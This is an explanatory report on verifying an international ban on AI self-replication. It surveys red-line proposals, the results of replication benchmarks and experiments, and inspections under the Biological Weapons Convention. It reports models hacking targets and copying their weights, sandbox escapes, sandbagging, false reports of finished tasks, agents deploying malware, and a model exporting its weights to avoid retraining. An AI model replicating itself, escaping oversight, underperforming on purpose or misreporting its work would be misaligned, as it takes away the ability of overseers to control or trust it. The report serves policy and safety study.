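# Could an international ban on autonomous AI replication be verified?

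## What would a ban on autonomous AI replication forbid?

Autonomous replication means an AI system setting up a working copy of itself on other hardware without human approval. Since 2024, groups of scientists and campaigners have proposed that governments prohibit it by international agreement. They are concerned about losing control, because a company can shut down a model that runs on its own machines but not copies it does not know about. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, researchers asked for "red lines" (prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow at all). If a system crossed one, it would be terminated immediately, "including all copies", which would require somebody to find them.

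No treaty bans autonomous AI replication. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The red-lines campaigners describe it as "essentially technology-neutral" on the website for their appeal, titled in French *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. Heads of government have begun to discuss verification. The signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published, want UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification", but they did not propose a replication ban. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among its urgent tasks. So far, a ban exists only as a few sentences in declarations, which do not all forbid the same thing.

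### What a copy needs

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. A long computation called training sets their values. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Running the model is called inference, and anyone who has the file can do it. An AI agent is a model plus ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back to the model.

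To run somewhere new, an AI system needs only ordinary things: its weights, a machine with enough memory to hold them, the software that loads them, and an account or a power supply that keeps the machine running. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in a single byte, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in a little over thirteen minutes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the model and a few more provide working memory. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen at about $500,000 in 2025, and cloud companies rent such chips by the hour. Much smaller models run on one chip.

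Developing a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips, so it needs far more compute (chips and data centres) than replication does. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt the most advanced training, think verification is practical because frontier development needs so many AI chips, which are expensive and specialised. That argument applies much less to finding a single runaway copy.

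The harder thing for a would-be replicator to get may be the weights themselves. Companies that sell access to a model normally keep its file on guarded servers, and a model can answer questions all day without any means of reading that file. With an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, the obstacle is gone, because the system can fetch its own file from a public site. (Researchers have already staged self-copying in test environments.)

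### Replication is not self-improvement

Many of the proposals address replication together with self-improvement, in which an AI system produces a more capable version of itself or a more capable successor. Either can happen without the other. A mediocre model that copies itself onto rented servers is a control problem even if it never becomes more capable, and a laboratory could have AI do all its research without any copy leaving the building.

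Replication and improvement through training also leave different traces. Training uses compute on a scale that outsiders may be able to notice. The draft by Scher and colleagues regulates it on that basis, prohibiting training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Copying involves no training run, so a verifier could enforce both thresholds perfectly and still miss every act of replication by an existing model.

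In 2026, political attention shifted towards AI self-improvement. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), published on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' website, has a clause against fully automated "recursive self-improvement" that humans cannot monitor and halt. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, have published the same clause. In September, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) from CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit self-improvement and immediately open negotiations on thresholds and an authority able to verify them. The statement does not mention replication, although CeSIA and The Future Society had helped launch the main campaign for AI red lines only a year before. If a replication ban is ever negotiated, it may well be as one clause of a wider agreement.

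### How the proposals word it

The usual starting point is the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the attendees.

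IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or the Beijing statement, sets out five red lines. The first is "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", and the others are power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The first rules out any system that can copy or improve itself, unless it needs "explicit human approval and assistance" to do so. The rule covers both making an exact copy and creating a new system "of similar or greater abilities".

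The wording is strict, perhaps stricter than anyone intended. *Approval and assistance* means that permission alone would not be enough. An agent would break the ban if an engineer told it to install itself on a second server but didn't help it do so. The words about new systems extend the ban to a model that trains a different, equally capable model, even if no files are moved. To enforce the ban, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

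The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* came eighteen months later, in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. CeSIA initiated it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and the campaign now has over 300 signatories. The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "clear and verifiable", with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

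The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by 300 eminent people, does not mention replication. The questions and answers accompanying the launch post, which has the same title, give eight examples of possible red lines. One is a prohibition on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. The organisers add that the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The signatories have therefore called for red lines in general, not for a ban on AI replication.

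The example is looser than the Beijing wording. It requires authorisation but not human help, and it covers only *significant* improvement.

Two other versions differ on a more important point, whether the ban covers a system's ability to replicate. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025), members of its council on AI wrote that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", which forbids the act but not the ability. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate". This covers the ability, with no exception for human approval, but only if the system was designed to have it. A model that picked up the skill as a by-product of learning to write software was arguably never designed for it.

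### Three different bans

These wordings describe three bans that a treaty could contain. They need separate names because verifying each one would mean looking for different things.

A *capability ban* forbids building systems that can replicate. The Beijing statement, the Global Call's example and the Future of Life Institute's declaration are all capability bans. The advantage of such a ban is that a breach exists, and tests can in principle detect it, before any copy has escaped. But the evidence is inside the model, so a verifier needs either access to the model or good reason to believe someone else's tests.

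It is also unclear what counts as *able* to replicate. A model that can replicate with internet access and a budget cannot do so on a sealed machine, and a little more training may supply a skill that testers found missing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill to ban superintelligence, addresses a similar difficulty by covering any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. A ban on the capability to replicate would probably need similar wording, which would cover a great many systems because much of what replication requires is general computer skills.

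The usual answer is to put the burden of proof on developers, as the scientists in Beijing did. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, supports the same approach and compares it to nuclear power, where an operator has to show an extremely low chance of failure before starting up. On whether developers of today's language models can prove that their systems will stay behind a given red line, the essay concludes that "probably they cannot". If that is right, a capability ban with that burden of proof would stop much of the current industry. Some supporters of the ban would accept that outcome, but most governments presumably would not.

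A *conduct ban* forbids making or letting a system replicate, regardless of what other systems might be able to do. The World Economic Forum's wording is closest, but it is addressed to AI systems, while a treaty binds states and, through their laws, companies and people. The forbidden act therefore has to be a human one, either causing the replication or allowing it. There is no evidence to find until someone breaks the ban, when it could be a file transfer, a log entry, or a copy running on a machine where nobody approved it.

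The OECD essay says replication should be easier to define than power-seeking because it "involves identifiable actions and outcomes". That is much truer of a conduct ban than a capability ban, but a conduct ban's boundaries still need careful definition. A commenter on the Global Call's launch post objected that the example would cover evolutionary algorithms, a long-established technique in which small candidate programs copy and vary themselves inside a larger program. Another reader replied that such copying stays contained. The definition at the start of this section resolves most of the objection because it covers only working copies of the AI system itself on other hardware.

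A *duty-of-care ban* forbids states to neglect the prevention of replication. None of the replication proposals above takes this form, but it could be modelled on a clause shared by the Rome signatories and The Elders, which says that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. The ban would apply the same rule to replication. The evidence of compliance would be laws, licences, security around weights, monitoring of data centres and a tested way of shutting copies down. Compliance depends on whether a state's precautions are reasonable, so a state could break the ban without any AI system having copied itself, or comply and still suffer an escape. Much of the evidence is public or easy to show, which makes this ban the least intrusive to check, but other governments would also learn the least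 from a finding of compliance about whether copies are loose.

### What verification is for

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It does not require certainty, which no arms treaty has ever achieved. American officials defended the nuclear agreements of the 1970s by a standard they called *adequate verification*, meaning that they could detect cheating on a scale that mattered in time to respond. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses an equivalent standard, "justified confidence in compliance", for countries that do not trust one another to enforce the rules on themselves. In this report, verification is adequate if it gives a fair chance of detecting a violation that matters, early enough to respond, without exposing unrelated secrets.

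A *fair chance* of detection can be well below certainty, since a government that risks exposure may decide that cheating is not worth it. An escaped AI system may not be deterred, which is one reason the odds of catching it matter too. *A violation that matters* excludes minor cases, such as a student getting a small model to copy itself between two laptops. Catching a violation *early enough* is hard when a copy takes minutes. Protecting secrets is also hard, because the weights an inspector might want to examine are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a leak would spread the file that the ban is meant to keep in place.

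### Why compare it with biological weapons?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, with its detailed technical rules and elaborate verification, as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI in general. START covered missiles and bombers, which are large and countable, as are big data centres. A single copy of a model is not, so the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (the Convention) is a better comparison for replication.

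The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. It prohibits any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with weapons and equipment for delivering such agents in war. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, legality depends on purpose and quantity, not on a list of banned germs. A flask of anthrax bacteria is therefore lawful in a vaccine laboratory but unlawful in a weapons programme. More than 180 states belong to the Convention, including the United States, Russia and China. It has no inspectorate, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose inspectorate has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks.

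The campaigners cite the Convention as proof that rivals can agree on a prohibition during a cold war. When a reader of the launch post suggested that its weak verification and the Soviet Union's violations made it a poor precedent, one of the organisers replied that they knew of these problems and that this was why the call mentions enforcement and verification. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether verification would have worked for biology if governments had agreed to it. The Convention's history provides a good deal of evidence on that question.

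Biological weapons and autonomously replicating AI are alike in three ways. Dangerous biological work fits in a small building that looks like any other laboratory, and a rack of chips running a forbidden copy looks like a rack running a permitted one. The skills and equipment used in medicine can also be used to make weapons. Counting stocks proves little, because someone can regrow a destroyed stock from one vial or restore a deleted model from one saved file.

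The comparison with biological weapons is weak in other respects. AI needs advanced chips, which a few firms make, and Scher and colleagues base their plan for tracking new chips on that concentrated supply chain. Biology has no such bottleneck, because many companies sell fermenters and dangerous microbes occur in nature. This makes verification easier for AI, although the advantage is smaller for a dozen chips than for ten thousand. Speed makes it harder, because a model can cross a border in the time it takes to copy a file, while a biological weapons programme has to grow, process and physically move its agent.

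Another mismatch concerns intent. The general purpose criterion depends on what people intend to do with a germ, which cannot form intentions itself. An AI system, however, might copy itself when no developer or government wanted it to. A conduct ban that borrowed the Convention's test of purpose could miss that case, leaving it to the duty of care. The Convention has a similar duty, in an article that obliges each member to prohibit *and prevent* the forbidden activities on its own territory.

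## How close are AI systems to copying themselves without human help?

Several open-weight models can already copy themselves to another computer and start the copy running, and in some tests the copy has then copied itself. In each case, researchers had told the model to copy itself and had made the other computer easy to enter. AI systems are forecast to copy themselves unasked onto machines whose owners are trying to keep them out, but they have not yet done so. Verifiers would want to know how quickly this is changing and what a copy physically consists of, since they would be looking for copies.

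### Testing the parts

In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a benchmark for the skills that autonomous replication requires. It covers four of them: getting hold of the model's own weights, obtaining money or compute, installing itself on the new hardware, and keeping its access while staying out of human control. The Institute split these skills into 20 families of tests with 86 individual tasks, though its announcement also gives the total as 65. In one family the model has to open an account with a cloud provider, and in another it has to get a forged identity document past a check. All the tests ran in a sealed-off environment, mostly with imitations of outside services such as payment companies.

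The best of the seven models tested passed 15 of the 20 task families, or 9 if only the hardest version of each counts. A model passed if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which requires a success rate of only about one in fifteen per attempt if the attempts are independent. This is a sensible way to detect abilities that are just emerging, but it is much less informative about a real escape, where the steps have to work one after another and a failed attempt may alert somebody.

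Models did well at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable machine or sending cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and they had trouble getting weights past realistic defences and setting up a copy that would keep running. Models also occasionally reported finishing a task they had never started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, so some low scores reflected these behaviours rather than inability.

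The AI Security Institute built the benchmark to identify models that probably can't replicate because they can't do the tasks involved. Passing every task would not show that a model can replicate. The benchmark can therefore help show that weak models lack the ability a capability ban would forbid, but it becomes less useful as models improve, and they improved quickly. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The strongest models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves on that compute and staying there.

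The Institute also checked whether models can hide their abilities and found that they can, at least when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 records of past tests found no model reasoning openly about underperforming without being told to, although the Institute says its monitors could have missed it. A government therefore couldn't be sure from a low test score that a model is unable to replicate.

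### Putting the parts together

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports more than a thousand runs testing the whole sequence at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. Each agent started on one machine and was told to break into a second, which ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw, and to install a working AI model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

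The improvement between two Anthropic models drew the most attention. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), while Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. These are small samples from a single target, but a rise from 2 successes to 29 is far too large to be luck. Both companies have released stronger models since.

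All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Including them would make little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs, but GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82, and its success rate across all runs was about 15%. The rate that excludes refusals is probably the better guide to what a determined person could get a model to do, since Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the instruction was worded.

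Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 got full control of the second machine in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8 and got a copy answering in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, moved the weights in all 35 and got a working copy in 29. So the older model could already break into this easy target, but it mostly lacked the skill to install a large model on an unfamiliar machine. The British tests had found the same weakness in 2025.

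The Claude and GPT models in the headline figure weren't copying themselves, though. They have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight Chinese model, to install instead. This report's definition of autonomous replication does not include one AI system setting up another.

The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B installed a working copy of its own weights in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse (19%), and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, also open-weight, did so in 16 of 48 (33%). Both rates are lower than 81%, but they matter more for a replication ban because no company can switch these models off.

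The Claude result still suggests a possible loophole in a ban. To keep operating beyond its maker's reach, whether on its own initiative or at a user's request, a closed model might install a capable open-weight model with the same instructions instead of copying its own weights. The Beijing statement's clause on creating systems of similar ability could cover this if the substitute is good enough, but a ban only on a model copying itself would not. Inspectors looking for unauthorized copies of Claude would also miss the problem, because they would find only the substitute, such as Qwen.

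Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the main series, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. It copied itself to the other three in turn, without human intervention, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the test while the last copy was still working.

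That was a single chain, run under easy conditions. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a well-run company would have, and the agent's instructions named the machine to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find its own targets, which would need both an exploitable flaw and an AI chip with enough memory. Few machines on the public internet have such chips. The researchers think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

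In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a specialist named Watkins raises another practical objection, that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins calls it currently infeasible for something as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, to replicate. This is a good argument about the largest models, but it is weaker for the ones that copied themselves in the study. The 122-billion-weight Qwen model is a file of about 119 gigabytes, the 27-billion-weight one is smaller, and companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size.

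Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that another group of researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow, built a similar system. It is a prototype worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) with an open-weight model inside it. According to CleverHans, the research group's website, the model fits on a single AI chip, and infected machines too weak to run it use a copy on a stronger machine. A worm of this kind could therefore occupy many more machines than there are copies of the model.

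Companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules even as AI systems have become better at it. Anthropic's policy once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but Air and colleagues note that Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release. A treaty that banned this ability therefore could not simply adopt a threshold that the leading companies already observe.

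### The TV boxes

The hardware obstacle would matter much less if household gadgets could hold a useful model. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Much of the argument that followed came from conflating their three main experiments.

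One experiment tested whether such hardware can run a capable model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 among them, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of a word, so a hundred-word paragraph would take nearly six minutes. People installed the model, so the experiment did not test whether a model could spread to the boxes by itself.

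Another experiment tested whether a small model can set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-weight model succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. It installed a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later generations, the success rate for setup rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Conventional malware can't learn to use an unfamiliar device in this way.

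The third experiment combined the steps on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the full cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the other. Smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

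Zhou and Freeman acknowledged how much they had simplified. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the two main limits. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small to hold it.

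Critics thought these limits invalidated the conclusion. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, the agents had explicit orders to spread, and the targets were unprotected. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

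Kurtzer is right that this was not self-replication. The eight machines received an 8-billion-weight model, while GLM-5.2, which did the work, stayed on its original server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Kurtzer is also right that nobody learned anything about breaking into a protected device. Zhou and Freeman seem to accept both points, since the post says, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

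The objection that the models were explicitly told to copy themselves carries less weight here, because a ban has to deal with people who would give such orders. It would be decisive only if the claim were that AI systems want to spread. The finding that survives the criticism is that models small enough for ordinary computers can now get inference running on most of the hardware they are given. In the Palisade result, Qwen models copied their own weights after getting past a real but weak barrier. Together, these results leave finding targets and getting past serious defences as the main untested steps.

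The forecast is less reliable than the experiments. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate from the past improvement of small models and expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which they call a rough estimate. If that happens, an agent would in principle no longer need a separate server. However, the small model would then have to run on the devices themselves, which would be slow. At the speed of the TV boxes, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to set up its next copy would need about three days.

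That fits the researchers' expectation that the number of infected devices would double every few days. This is slower than an ordinary computer worm, but if nothing stopped it, doubling every three days would turn one infected device into a million in two months. Whether anyone could detect the software on household equipment in that time is a separate question from whether it can run there.

### Agents that left their test environments

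All of these were staged experiments. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed several cases in which agents got out of the environments they were supposed to work in.

An early version of Claude Mythos escaped its sandbox during a test and gained access to the internet, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, which is somewhat scornful of the publicity around the incident. An OpenAI model reached the internet from a test by exploiting a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Then, in July, Anthropic announced that its models had compromised real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected, so the models did not need to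 escape. They attacked real computers as if these were part of the exercise.

None of these accounts describes an agent copying itself. Air and colleagues state that the Mythos incident involved no transfer of weights. The other reports describe agents that reached or compromised outside systems. An agent's weights normally stay on the company's servers while its commands take effect elsewhere, so the company can still stop an agent that has "escaped" in the sense the news reports use.

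Anthropic's follow-up also shows what a company can reconstruct afterwards. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. A search like this can cover a lot of activity if the company has kept the records. But outsiders have to take the result on trust, and Anthropic used its own model as the reviewer. Because the search looked for internet access, it might also miss a copy made between two machines inside the company's own network.

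Another Anthropic experiment involved self-replicating malware, which is different from a model copying itself but easy to confuse with it. The company had three Claude agents rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, each concluded within four hours that the others were deliberately obstructing it, and agents released self-replicating malware against their rivals. Malware written by a model is an ordinary small program that does not contain the model, so it can spread without copying the model.

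The evidence on whether a system would copy itself without being asked is mixed. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, but researchers can provoke them. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took an opportunity to export its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

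Some models tend to copy themselves under some conditions, and nobody has a good estimate of how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. For now, a person who downloads an open-weight model and tells it to spread is more likely to break a ban than a model acting on its own. That could change if companies keep training agents to pursue long tasks by themselves, since an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish copying itself.

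### What a copy runs on

At one byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs about 27 gigabytes of memory. Developers can store the weights less precisely, often in half a byte each, which halves the memory needed but somewhat reduces the model's quality. This lets a model run on a device that most people wouldn't think of as an AI computer.

Adrian Saxton, who writes about AI security, tested the bottom of the range after reading Anthropic's post. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a 1-billion-weight model on a small home-automation board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second while the board continued its normal work. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one failure, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. A model four times the size would have needed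 more memory than the board had to spare.

At the other end, Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of at least 63 H100 chips. Even a large network of weak devices would provide less computing power than that many H100s. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. 华尔街见闻 relays the Anthropic researchers' estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model, with a combined output equal to about 40 H100s.

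The table is ordered from the data centre down to the household. Models have copied themselves in the settings covered by the middle rows. In the household rows, a person or something else installed the model, and no published test has yet shown a model on a household device making a working copy of itself.

| Model | Hardware that can hold it | Approximate cost | Who installed the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
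| Largest frontier models, perhaps 5 trillion weights (Nolan) | At least 63 H100 chips at one byte per weight | Millions of dollars to buy, at the chip prices Scher and colleagues give | No test of self-copying |
| Model with 1 trillion weights | 16 H100 chips | $500,000 to buy (Scher and colleagues) | No test of self-copying |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 122 billion weights (Air and colleagues) | 2 H100 chips | $5–8 an hour to rent | The model itself, in 9 of 47 runs |
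| Qwen3.6-27B, 27 billion weights (Air and colleagues) | 1 A100, an older data-centre chip; small enough for a top gaming card | $1–2 an hour to rent | The model itself, in 16 of 48 runs |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion weights (Nolan) | 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB each | $825 to buy | Researchers |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (华尔街见闻) | Hobbyist AI board, Mac or gaming PC | Price of an ordinary computer or less | A different AI model |
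| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights (Saxton) | One home-automation board with 4 GB | Less than a tank of petrol | The board's owner |

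## What did inspectors find when they looked for biological weapons?

The best evidence on whether inspectors could have verified the Biological Weapons Convention's ban comes from the 1990s, when foreign experts searched for secret weapons programmes in the Soviet Union (later Russia) and in Iraq. Both governments at first falsely denied having one. The experts walked through buildings where the work had taken place, but what they saw there rarely proved anything by itself. None of these visits took place under the Convention.

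### Why the Convention has no inspectors

The first British proposals, made between 1968 and 1970, were stronger than the treaty that opened for signature in 1972. They gave the UN Secretary-General a role in investigating alleged breaches. According to *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001), American and Soviet negotiators removed that role in talks with each other between April and August 1971, along with every mention of research and the explicit ban on using the weapons. Sims blames the haste of President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who wanted almost any treaty quickly so that they could finish SALT I, an agreement on nuclear missiles.

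With more time, the negotiators might have kept the investigating role, but they were very unlikely to get an inspectorate. According to a 2019 paper from CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspection until 1986 or 1987. In 1971 the realistic choice was between a ban without inspection and no ban.

Members were left with a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, even one into its own conduct. Sweden's Alva Myrdal led a failed attempt to keep the veto out of the fact-finding stage. No member used the procedure for 47 years. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* records that Russia was the first to use it, in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine. The Council turned down its request for an investigation.

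### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union broke the ban almost from the start. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that served as cover for developing and producing biological weapons, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the later visits to Soviet and Russian sites. The armed forces also had their own biological facilities, and an accident at one of them drew Western attention to the programme.

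In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed 64 people, according to *Anthrax* (Guillemin, 1999). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies believed that people had inhaled spores from a military laboratory. Anthrax from meat attacks the gut, while inhaled anthrax attacks the lungs, and defectors' reports in 1979 suggested that the victims had the lung disease.

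The Convention obliges its members to consult one another over such problems. The United States had consulted the Soviet government three times by 1981, and each time the Soviet government repeated the meat story and considered its duty to consult fulfilled. Since 1980, any member had also been able to call a meeting of experts from all the member states. The United States did not call one, which Sims considers a missed opportunity. A meeting might have embarrassed the Soviet government, but that government would still have had no obligation to open the laboratory.

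Outsiders established the cause only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) determined where the victims had lived and worked. They had help from local pathologists who had done autopsies in 1979 and kept material from the victims. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the facility through the air, a finding Meselson called "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

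Tracing the spores to their source took fifteen years. The decisive evidence was a map of the city and a weather record, neither of which required anyone to enter the laboratory. This evidence did not show what the spores were for, which was the legal question under the general purpose criterion.

### What a defector made possible

By the mid-1980s, American and British intelligence services had collected a great deal of worrying information about Soviet laboratories, but their political leaders had not acted on it. That changed after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. Pasechnik had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to slides from CISSM (2013), and could describe the programme from the inside. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed in 1990 to let a joint team visit.

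The governments first had to negotiate how long the team could stay, what counted as part of a site and which vaccinations the visitors needed. The Soviet authorities used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991, the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that chambers for testing explosive dispersal were for agricultural projects and that an enclosed milling machine was for grinding salt.

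A visitor who knew nothing about the institute could not have refuted the story about the salt. The team didn't believe it, because Pasechnik had already told them about the work there. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, had taken part in these visits on the Soviet side. He also defected, and after reaching the United States in 1992 he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the team.

### The trilateral visits

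Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention. That September, the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended offensive research and dismantled its experimental production lines. It also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. Visits to military sites were to take place "on a reciprocal basis", according to the American announcement posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Experts were also to look for equipment or excess capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose.

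The first event under the agreement was a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute in November 1992. Kelly recalls that the Russian academics who were supposed to investigate looked on while the American and British observers asked the questions. The academics found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. A British minister told Parliament that American and British teams then visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). They went to a veterinary institute at Pokrov, chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and, for a second time, Obolensk.

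The visitors were entitled to see only four sites, so the definition of a site mattered. Berdsk and Omutninsk each shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. The legal boundaries of a site were used instead of the physical ones, and the Russian side would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site.

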